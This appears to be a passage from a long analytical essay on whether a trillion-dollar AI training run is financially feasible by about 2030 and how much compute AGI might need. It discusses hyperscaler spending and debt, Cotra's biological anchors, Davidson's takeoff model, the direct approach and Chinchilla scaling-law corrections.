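The waits are still real. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft cut $5 billion from its planned spending for the year because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity. That is a small cut to a budget of $175 billion. The argument about investors may also be wrong for now, because they have mostly paid for each new generation of data centres without waiting for returns on the last, and the 2025 forecast depends on their waiting.

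### The companies that pay

Most AI data centres belong to a few very large technology companies, often called hyperscalers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald estimates that they plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Across all companies, AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, which is almost 1% of world output, or 3% of US GDP.

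The hyperscalers can no longer cover their capital spending from the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI (2026) fitted trends to the accounts of Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and found capital spending growing about 70% a year against 23% for operating cash flow. It expected spending to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That seems to have happened slightly earlier, since Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending began to exceed operating cash flow in the second quarter. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays figures from the Financial Times. Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

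All five companies remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its years of use. They are borrowing and selling shares to cover the gap. The Decoder reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion in equity, and the five hyperscalers sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that hyperscaler spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, leaving a shortfall of about $163 billion. The companies borrowed more than that in those nine months, so they look able to cover the 2027 shortfall.

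The same trends can't continue until 2030. If spending and operating cash flow met at about $840 billion a year, four times the third-quarter figure, then four more years of growth at 70% and 23% would take spending to about $7 trillion a year and cash flow to about $1.9 trillion. The companies would have to raise about $5 trillion a year from outsiders. Their spending will have to grow more slowly unless their cash flow grows much faster than it has.

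Investors are already uneasy, and the four largest spenders lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results. Oracle, which has the weakest finances of the five, expects its capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). This is the first concrete plan for a plateau from any of the five. But Alphabet has more than $1 trillion in purchase commitments and future leases, which would make its spending hard to stop quickly.

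### How the leading laboratories can keep growing for now

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's only while its share of the total is rising. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. Suppose two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

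After that, the companies can grow only as fast as the whole industry. For compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its AI capital spending every year, even with chips getting cheaper. Merely doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. If it hasn't, Epoch still doesn't expect progress to stop, since a constant budget adds new chips every year.

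This version of Nesov's argument is more precise and puts the slowdown a little later. It also shows why the leading companies can seem to face no limit in 2026 while the industry as a whole approaches one.

Anthropic's recent financing shows how a company can obtain more computing power than it could buy with its own money. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, it announced $50 billion of data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan that Anthropic didn't have to borrow directly. In the largest deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. The chips serve as collateral, and if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from supplying them, covers most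 of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the debt Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, which seems right for projects of this size. The lenders behind the chip deal want to extend it to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would cost about $760 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. At that scale the guarantees could become the weak point. If demand for AI were lower than expected, several developers might stop paying at once, and the same few suppliers would have to cover the losses while their own sales were falling.

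SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to invest $278 billion in 2027 to expand its Colossus data centres, according to Finance.ua. Such plans are often delayed, and the money wouldn't all go to one training system. But the planned sum is twice what Nesov considered borderline plausible for 2028.

### How much a profit-seeking developer should spend

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask how fast training budgets could grow if a developer cared only about profit. Their developer chooses a model with n parameters, trains it on d tokens and then sells t tokens of output. Its profit is

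t × (ω f(q) − δt) − (6nd + 2nt) / E

The first bracket is the price of a token, which rises with the model's quality q and falls as the developer sells more tokens; ω and δ are constants. The second part is the cost of compute, which is the FLOP used for training (6nd, by the usual rule) and for serving customers (2nt), divided by E, the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Quality improves only if parameters n and data d increase together.

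The result depends mostly on f, which describes how much customers value a better model. Given recent rates of improvement in chips and algorithms, optimal training spending can grow at most 4.11x a year if each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price, and at most 7.59x if price rises in direct proportion to quality. Hao and Merrill compare these limits with the 5x growth in training compute. They conclude that developers are spending too much under the first assumption, which Hao and Merrill consider a reasonable default, but not under the second.

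The first of those conclusions appears to mix units. The formula for the ceiling is in dollars, while the 5x is growth in FLOP. Training cost has grown about 3.5x a year, below even the lower ceiling. The mismatch disappears if chips stop getting cheaper, because dollars and FLOP would grow at the same rate. But the ceilings then fall to 3x and 4.66x, and continuing at 5x would exceed both. Staying under a ceiling also doesn't show that the spending is wise, since the most profitable rate could be much lower.

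The theory assumes a monopoly, so it leaves out developers who overspend because they fear losing to a rival. It also assumes that the value of extra quality never accelerates and that AI doesn't help to improve AI. Someone who expects AGI soon would reject the last two assumptions. The theory therefore best describes a world in which AI remains an ordinary product. In that world it supports the third position, because rapid growth in training budgets is justified only if chips or algorithms keep improving. If developers run out of data, cheaper chips even reduce the most profitable training budget, because the developer has nothing more to train on.

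### Could revenue pay for the cluster?

One objection is that revenue has been growing about as fast as spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. Much of the recent growth came from coding agents. Anthropic alone had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, although it counts sales through cloud companies more generously than OpenAI does.

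A trillion-dollar cluster of 26 gigawatts would cost roughly $220 billion a year to own and run, at about $8.5 billion per gigawatt. That is 3.4 times Anthropic's revenue in July 2026, and Anthropic would reach it by mid-2030 if its revenue grew 36% a year. More realistically, compute on this scale might take half of a company's revenue, with the rest going to staff, other data centres and profit. Anthropic would then need revenue of about $440 billion a year by the same date, which would require growth of about 60% a year, and it has been growing many times faster than that.

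So the first trillion-dollar cluster seems to require only a very successful software business that keeps growing, even at well below its recent rate, and not AGI or a transformed economy. This weakens the third position more as a claim about the trillion-dollar run than as a claim about the larger runs after it. A $10 trillion cluster would need more than $2 trillion a year just to cover its costs, and no company today earns close to that.

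Revenue could still disappoint. You and Bye note that the two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 but took around four months to double again. Coding may prove to have been an unusually easy market, and growth may slow as it did after the burst that followed ChatGPT's reception in 2023. Profit is less certain than revenue. Anthropic has reported its first profit, but OpenAI's latest quarterly loss grew faster than its sales, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

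A second reply is that AGI would be worth the investment. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argued in 2024 that a system able to replace much of their labour would justify investing trillions. If the system's owners collected 1% of those earnings, they would receive $600 billion a year, more than enough to pay for the cluster.

However, this assumes that investors know the cluster will produce such a system, when they have to pay for it before they can find out. Epoch AI discusses an economic model which implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but calls that result dubious. A large potential payoff makes investors willing to take more risk, but someone who thinks the chance of success is one in fifty will still want to see a smaller cluster work first. The second reply therefore depends on the first, because partial automation has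 to earn enough money early enough to make the next purchase look reasonable.

### Governments

A government could pay without expecting a profit, and a trillion dollars spread over four years is less than 1% of US GDP a year. Epoch AI mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as one way to shorten the waits, because a state can spend heavily at the start and speed up permits. The project would still need the same memory, packaging lines and transformers as everyone else, and if their supply were already the limit, it would mostly be taking them from private buyers. Its biggest advantage might be that it could combine several companies' machines for one run, which no company can do alone.

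Governments or developers could also stop the growth on purpose. Some developers paused training in 2026, and there were calls for the whole field to slow down. A pause in training has little effect on the size of later runs unless construction stops too. If new chips keep arriving during a two-month pause, the developer resumes with a larger cluster and is at most two months behind. A pause could delay the trillion-dollar run by years only if it also stopped orders for chips, buildings and power.

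Spending figures for autumn 2026 show no sign of a slowdown. Between July and October, the four largest hyperscalers lowered the upper end of their combined spending plans for the year by only $5 billion, because of Microsoft's late deliveries. A lasting agreement to limit training runs could still stop scaling well before the money ran out, but unlike the other limits here, nobody can estimate it from prices or construction times.

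## How much training compute AGI might need

A trillion-dollar run would use roughly 3.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and nobody knows whether AGI needs more or less than that. Researchers have estimated the requirement by comparing machines with the human brain and by extrapolating scaling laws. Their estimates range from less compute than GPT-4 used to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the estimated chance that a trillion-dollar run is enough depends heavily on how one spreads probability across that range.

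### How fast the brain computes

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how fast a computer would have to run to do what a brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a method that adds up the computation needed to reproduce the brain's mechanisms. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal about once a second. If a computer can reproduce the effect of a signal with one floating-point operation (FLOP) or so, it needs up to about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

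Carlsmith considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second a plausible range for matching the human brain's performance on tasks. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. He also scaled up from parts of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy use, but neither method changed his mind much. He called the figures back-of-the-envelope calculations and warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates.

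A single H100 already runs at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If Carlsmith is right, that is fast enough, although a machine also needs sufficient memory and quick access to it. The software is still missing, and he says it may be very hard to create. Developers now create such software by training, which takes far more compute than running the result. One image-recognition network he mentions used about a billion times as much compute in training as it needs to classify a single picture.

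### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used Carlsmith's work to estimate how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with 2020 methods. She called a model transformative if its copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from the definition of AGI used here, but Epoch AI's summary of her report, *Grokking Bioanchors*, suggests that she would have used the same anchors for somewhat different definitions.

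Each anchor is a different estimate of how much compute went into "training" the human brain, or would go into training a network like it.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
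| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

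The evolution anchor assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode worm. The three neural-network anchors, which carry most of the weight, come from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K P^α

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience. Cotra put it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central figure for the brain, to allow for less efficient design. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. K P^α is the number of horizons the model needs, where P is its number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K and α come from scaling laws. For the short-horizon anchor, a typical H is about 30 seconds, and a total of 10³² FLOP implies about 3 × 10¹⁴ horizons, or roughly one for each parameter.

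The horizon length, H, is Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, since she thought any value from one second to several years was plausible. A model learning to answer customer-service calls gets useful feedback on almost every word. But evolution may have shaped some human abilities, such as planning a career, through results that took years to appear, and a model might need equally slow feedback to acquire them. She did expect training with short horizons to achieve a lot. In July 2020 she described training a model to write code by rewarding it when the program ran and passed its tests, which is close to what developers do now.

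Cotra combined the anchors by giving each a distribution of possible values and averaging the distributions using the weights. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview, she said the result covers about 22 orders of magnitude. She then projected when a developer could afford each amount of compute, and estimated about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a median date of about 2050.

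### The anchor that training runs have already passed

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* gives the basic calculation, which takes 30 years or so as a round billion seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Google's PaLM passed that amount by 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 500 times the lifetime figure, and it isn't AGI.

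This rules out the idea that a machine will match a person once it has done as much arithmetic as a brain does while growing up, but it doesn't show why the idea fails. Carlsmith's central figure could be too low, but even at 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, the top of the range he found plausible, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 4 has also passed. Only his figure of 10²¹, which he thought unlikely to be too low, gives a lifetime total (10³⁰ FLOP) larger than the trillion-dollar run. Present methods may instead learn less from each operation than a brain does, which is Sutskever's view. Or evolution may give children so much of a head start that counting only their own lifetime leaves out most of the computation, which is closer to Amodei's view.

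Cotra didn't expect the unadjusted figure to be enough. She raised it to 10²⁸, partly because machines that people design are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Even then, she gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, the lowest of any. On her figures, a trillion-dollar run using the methods of 2020 would use 35 times as much compute as this anchor requires, but would fall short of the next one by a factor of nearly 300.

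### How better algorithms change the comparison

Training methods will improve between 2020 and 2030, so Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed every two to three years, or a little faster or slower depending on the anchor. She said she had done very little research on this part of her model, which turned out to matter most. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts her assumed rate of progress at about 1.3x a year and compares it with Epoch AI's estimate of 3x.

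Over ten years, a gain of 1.3x a year compounds to 14x, and 3x a year to about 59,000x. At the slower rate, a trillion-dollar run in 2030 would be equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms, still one-twentieth of the short-horizon anchor. At the faster rate, it would be equivalent to 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which exceeds the short-horizon and genome anchors and comes close to the medium-horizon anchor, the one with the largest weight.

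Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. According to the retrospective, putting Epoch AI's growth rates into a later model built on the same framework gives about 2030. Alexander concludes that Cotra's approach was largely sound and that one bad parameter made the forecast wrong.

He is right about the growth rates, but correcting them changes only the estimate of how quickly developers are increasing training compute. The estimate of how much compute AGI requires stays the same. The evidence that the anchors were in the right place is an impression that they fit how far AI seems to have come and how far it seems to have left to go, and no one can check the requirement until a developer meets it.

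Alexander also thinks events have ruled out horizons of seconds, because models that aren't AGI can already do tasks that take people much longer than that. This seems to confuse two measures. METR's time horizon is the length of task a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's is the amount of experience needed for one useful lesson in training. Models trained mostly on next-token prediction, which gives feedback at every token, now complete tasks that take a person hours. If anything, that suggests models can learn to do long tasks from short lessons, which would favour the anchors that require less compute.

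### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarizes his argument with examples from engineering: planes don't flap their wings, and nobody could have worked out an engine's fuel needs by studying leg muscles. Yudkowsky reluctantly offered his own anchor, somewhere between a human childhood and the whole of evolution. On the figures above, that is anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range too wide to narrow the question much.

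One reply is that the anchors can be useful without being accurate. Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky's blog, points out that models will soon be comparable in size to the human brain for the first time, and that if trends continue, even the most extreme anchors may become affordable this century. Neither point depends on a particular median. But the reply is little help with questions about a run in 2030, because "this century" covers so many years.

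Yudkowsky's other objection was that any estimate based on 2020 methods would become irrelevant when someone found a quite different method. He thought that if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. Cotra partly agreed, and thought her model gave too low a probability for later decades because the field would have found other routes by then. Alexander replies that no such shift has happened so far and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends, although he says Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late.

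A new method could reduce the compute needed for AGI so much that a run far smaller than a trillion dollars would be enough. But if AGI arrives only because of such a method, then compute with ordinary progress was not enough, however many FLOP the run used.

### Davidson's model

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, starts from the same framework and adds AI's effect on its own development. In his model, abilities rise continuously with more training compute and better algorithms. He asks how much more of both it takes to go from AI that can do 20% of human cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. As systems automate more tasks, they earn developers more money and do more of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up the last part of the transition.

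Davidson based his estimate of the compute needed for full automation mostly on Cotra's anchors. His central value was about 10³⁶ FLOP with early-2020s methods, nearly three million times the compute of the trillion-dollar run. His median date was still 2043, about ten years earlier than Cotra's original one, because in his model automation speeds up further progress enough to close much of that gap. The model therefore quantifies the claim that compute is enough because it speeds up research.

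*Takeoff speeds update* (2025) revised the model using newer data. It found that inputs to AI had been growing about five times faster than Davidson had assumed. It also lowered the estimate of the compute needed for full automation. Tests and surveys suggested that AI could already do something like 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, and under the model's assumptions about how compute relates to automation, that much capability at today's compute implies a lower requirement. The projected date for full automation moved from around 2040 to 2030 or earlier.

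Estimating AGI's compute needs by working backwards from partial automation is better than estimating them from biology, because it uses evidence about actual AI systems. But the method is still fragile, because it assumes that the remaining tasks get harder at a known rate. A few tasks that resist automation, such as deciding which research is worth doing, could hold up the rest until training compute has grown by many orders of magnitude.

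### A bound from scaling laws

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI avoided biology altogether with what they called the "direct approach". *Now this is forecasting*, an explanation of their method, describes it as combining scaling laws with projections of future compute to predict when models will cross a chosen level of performance. The level they chose is text that a reader can't tell from a person's. The reasoning goes like this:

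1. In the scaling law given earlier, a model's loss L approaches a floor E, the unpredictability of text itself. The difference L − E measures how far the model's predictions are from the real pattern of human writing.
2. Imagine an ideal judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to decide whether a model or a person wrote it. Each token the model writes gives the judge, on average, L − E units of evidence.
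3. To go from even odds to 90% confidence, the judge needs ln 9, or about 2.2 units. That takes about 2.2 / (L − E) tokens.
4. If the judge still can't tell after a text as long as a scientific paper, the model can presumably write papers as good as those people write.
5. The scaling law then gives the compute at which L − E is small enough.

Barnett and Besiroglu intend the result as an upper bound, because a system could do excellent research while sounding nothing like a person. Human judges are also much worse than the ideal judge, so the estimate allows for them to need more text to reach a verdict.

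The compute requirement depends heavily on how much more text human judges need than an ideal judge to detect the model. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, and the best division of compute between parameters and data, L − E is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. For the trillion-dollar run it would be about 0.03, and the ideal judge would detect the model after about 70 tokens. To go undetected by the ideal judge for 10,000 tokens, roughly a paper's length, the model would need more than 10⁴³ FLOP. That figure drops to about 10³⁷ if human judges need 10 times as much text as the ideal one, and to about 3 × 10³² if they need 50 times as much.

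Because the exponent is so small, every tenfold change in the length of the task or the skill of the judge changes the compute estimate by a factor of about three million. The direct approach therefore relies on a guess about the judge instead of a guess about the brain, and is about as uncertain. It also assumes that the training text shows how people do the work. A finished paper leaves out most of the failed experiments and discarded drafts, so a model that imitated papers perfectly might still be unable to do a scientist's work.

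### Estimates from model size

Two rougher estimates put the requirement closer to the trillion-dollar run. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, Boaz Barak considered a system that could work as an above-average employee in many remote jobs, which is close to the definition of AGI used here. He guessed from how test scores rose with model size that 10 to 100 trillion parameters might be enough, or nearly enough. Training models of that size on 20 tokens per parameter would take between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ FLOP. By the same rule, the trillion-dollar run would train a model of about 54 trillion parameters, which is within his range.

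Barak assumed for his calculation that scale is all a system needs, though he didn't believe it. He thought such a model might be the core of a system that could replace a human worker, but would need ideas beyond scale to remember last year's work and to keep a long series of actions on course.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) used Carlsmith's range to estimate how large a model would have to be to match anything a brain can do in one second. It gave an upper bound of 2 trillion to 20,000 trillion parameters, assuming that a system could chain such one-second steps into longer reasoning. Applying the later rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 used the amount at the bottom of this range, so by this estimate the requirement could be slightly more than that or eight orders of magnitude more.

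### "This decade or bust"

Such a range leaves it uncertain how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI needs. In an addendum to its first chapter, Situational Awareness argues that people should therefore spread their probability of AGI's arrival over orders of magnitude, not years, which gives a larger share to a decade that crosses more of them. Aschenbrenner says this reasoning changed his mind. He once thought AGI was roughly equally likely to arrive in any decade of the century, and it seemed arrogant to him to single out the present one.

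By his count, we will cross more than ten orders of magnitude this decade. Moore's law, the trend in the number of transistors on a chip, delivered only 1 to 1.5 per decade even at its best. His total looks about right if a trillion-dollar run happens in 2030. Training compute would rise by about six orders of magnitude from GPT-3 to that run, and ten years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year would add nearly five.

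He also argues that much of this growth can happen only once. A company can go from spending a million dollars on a model to building a trillion-dollar cluster, but going much higher would take too large a share of the economy, which grows about 2% a year. Chip designers have gained a lot by specialising in AI and using less precise arithmetic, but they can't repeat those gains. Research on algorithms will also slow once most of the available talent is working on it. If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, he expects progress to become a "slow slog".

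The part about algorithms matters most, and he calls it the hardest to predict. Even if budgets stayed flat, cheaper chips and a 3x annual improvement in algorithms would together raise effective compute about 4.5x a year. That is a tenfold rise about every 18 months, compared with every ten months today. Growth would still be substantial, so the slog he describes also requires algorithmic progress to slow.

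Aschenbrenner's conclusion is also more modest than his title suggests. He says the single most likely year for AGI is later this decade, and that people can reasonably disagree about the median. For example, 2029 could be the most likely year even if the chance of AGI by 2030 were only one in four.

### Putting a number on it

A simple calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose AGI needs more compute than Grok 4 used, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and no more than 10³⁶. Suppose also that every order of magnitude in between is equally likely to contain the requirement. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior. The range covers 9.3 orders of magnitude. A run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, slightly less than the trillion-dollar run, covers the first 2.8 of them, so the chance that it is enough is

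2.8 / 9.3 ≈ 30%.

If the upper end is Cotra's evolution anchor, 10⁴¹, the range grows to 14.3 orders of magnitude and the chance falls to 19%.

These figures are for compute alone, with the methods of 2025. If algorithms improve for five years before the run, each FLOP goes further:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Upper end 10³⁶ | Upper end 10⁴¹ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 19% |
| 2x | 46% | 30% |
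| 3x | 56% | 36% |
| 6x | 72% | 47% |

Within each column, the results vary with a quantity that researchers can at least try to measure. The columns differ because they assume different upper limits, and no experiment supports either limit. Someone who thinks present systems are close to AGI might set the limit at 10³¹, which would give the run a 65% chance of success on raw compute alone and a 100% chance if algorithms improve 3x a year. A critic like LeCun would object to the whole range because it leaves out the possibility that no amount of compute is enough. Giving that possibility a 40% probability lowers the 56% in the table to 33%.

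A log-uniform prior is a strong assumption, although it can look neutral because it treats every order of magnitude alike. Under this prior, the next tenfold increase in training compute is as likely to produce AGI as a tenfold increase far beyond anything people have built. Evidence about today's models should change that. The next few orders of magnitude should get more weight if the models already do most of what a remote worker does, and less if they lack even one essential ability that hasn't improved with scale.

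The method would not have done especially well in the past either. In 2020, someone using the same prior, spread from GPT-3's compute up to 10³⁶ FLOP, would have given a 26% chance that a run the size of Grok 4 would be enough for AGI, or 45% with algorithms improving 3x a year. One miss doesn't refute a 45% forecast, but the forecaster couldn't have determined from the calculation whether 45% was too high, and the same is true of the 56% for 2030.

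## What another tenfold of training compute buys

A trillion-dollar run would use about 700 times as much compute as Grok 4, or a little less than three tenfold increases. Researchers have found from past increases that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute lowers the loss by a small and fairly predictable amount. They disagree about how much that matters, and about how much reinforcement learning gains from more compute.

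### Two formulas for the same tenfold

Kaplan and colleagues found that when a model is the best size for its compute budget C,

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Ten thousand times the compute cuts it by 37%.

The later formula from Hoffmann and colleagues includes the floor E, which they estimated at 1.69, with exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. If the developer divides each budget between the two in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as

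L − E ∝ C^(−0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62) ≈ C^−0.15

Ten times the compute then removes 30% of what is left above the floor, and ten thousand times removes 76%.

These constants are wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the same formula and got different answers. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed, and rounding one exponent in the published paper made the predictions even worse. The corrected floor is 1.82 and the exponents are 0.35 and 0.37, so each tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the loss above the floor.

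| Increase in compute | Total loss, Kaplan and colleagues | Loss above the floor, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss above the floor, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | −11% | −30% | −34% |
| 100x | −21% | −51% | −56% |
| 1,000x | −29% | −65% | −71% |
| 10,000x | −37% | −76% | −81% |

The later formulas predict a larger percentage drop, but only in the part of the loss above a fixed floor, which is much smaller than the total. With Hoffmann's constants, a model pretrained with all of Grok 4's compute would have a loss of about 1.78, only 0.09 above the floor. The trillion-dollar run would lower the total loss to about 1.72, a fall of 3%, whereas Kaplan's formula predicts a fall of 28%.

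The run would therefore reduce total loss by 3%, but it would remove nearly two-thirds of the remaining error, which is the loss's distance from the floor. The second measure is probably better. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that adding a random string to every text would raise the loss by a fixed amount without making the model any worse. They suggested that distance from the floor means more than total loss, and that even a small reduction in that distance might bring a significant gain in ability. Branwen's argument about what a model still has to learn depends on the same idea.

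Small changes in the constants also greatly change estimates of the compute AGI needs. The direct approach described earlier gave about 3 × 10³² FLOP if human judges need 50 times as much text as an ideal judge. The corrected constants lower that to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, only five times the compute of the trillion-dollar run.

### How far the formulas reach

Kaplan's formula predicts that loss keeps falling toward zero as compute grows, so it must fail somewhere, and the team estimated where. Their rule for efficient training increased the amount of data slowly, and a separate law they had fitted gave the lowest loss possible with a given amount of data. Beyond about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the formula predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The team expected their laws to break down at or before that point. GPT-4 used more than 20 times that much compute. For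 the trillion-dollar run, the formula gives a loss of about 0.9, roughly half of what the team thought might be the natural unpredictability of text.

The formula with a floor doesn't contradict itself in this way, but it is also based on small models. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann's team used budgets of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They tested the resulting advice by training Chinchilla with about 200 times that much compute, and the advice held up. The trillion-dollar run would use about 600,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla. The team also noticed that the best results did not lie on a perfectly straight line even within their data, so projections from the smallest models differed from those from the largest.

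The floor is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03. On their constants, the trillion-dollar run would end about 0.015 above the floor, which is half the standard error. So we can't tell from the formula whether such a model would have learned nearly all it can from text or would still have much left to learn.

### The argument from diminishing returns

AI has improved quickly as developers scaled up their models, yet the scaling laws that encouraged them to do so show very poor returns. With Kaplan's exponent, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has called this contrast the "scaling paradox".

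Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion buys the same improvement as raising it from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Altman still thought the spending made sense, because he expected equal steps in intelligence to have rapidly growing economic value.

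With logarithmic returns, improvement slows as soon as compute grows more slowly, as it would if budgets levelled off. Diminishing returns therefore strengthen the third position, that spending stops growing too soon. They are weaker evidence for the second, since models would still improve, though slowly.

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But scores on any test must flatten as they approach 100%, and Shukla's curve is anchored to just two models. He also treats a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. His curve reaches that score at about 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what GPT-4 used, so the test is a poor measure of the distance to AGI.

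### Small gains and long tasks

The main reply to Ord is that a small improvement at each step can matter a great deal over a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions as LeCun's argument about reliability and draw the opposite lesson. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can complete at success rate s has

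H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At a success rate of 50%, a model that is 99% accurate can manage about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% lengthens that to 693. On a test of single steps, the improvement is less than one percentage point and looks like a plateau.

The formula is right, but returns to compute still diminish. Going from 99% to 99.9% means cutting the error rate tenfold. If errors fell only as fast as the loss above its floor does under Hoffmann's constants, that would take about three million times as much compute. Under the same assumption, the trillion-dollar run would lengthen the tasks a Grok-sized model could complete by a factor of 2.7.

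Real progress has been faster than this calculation predicts. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Training compute grows about 2.6x in that time, which should lengthen the tasks models can complete by only 15%. Errors that matter in software work must therefore have fallen much faster than loss, perhaps because of better training and longer reasoning as well as larger models.

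To test how scale affects performance on long tasks, Sinha and colleagues designed one that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without reasoning steps, even the best model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish. The team declined to call this a scaling law because they had at most four sizes of any one model family.

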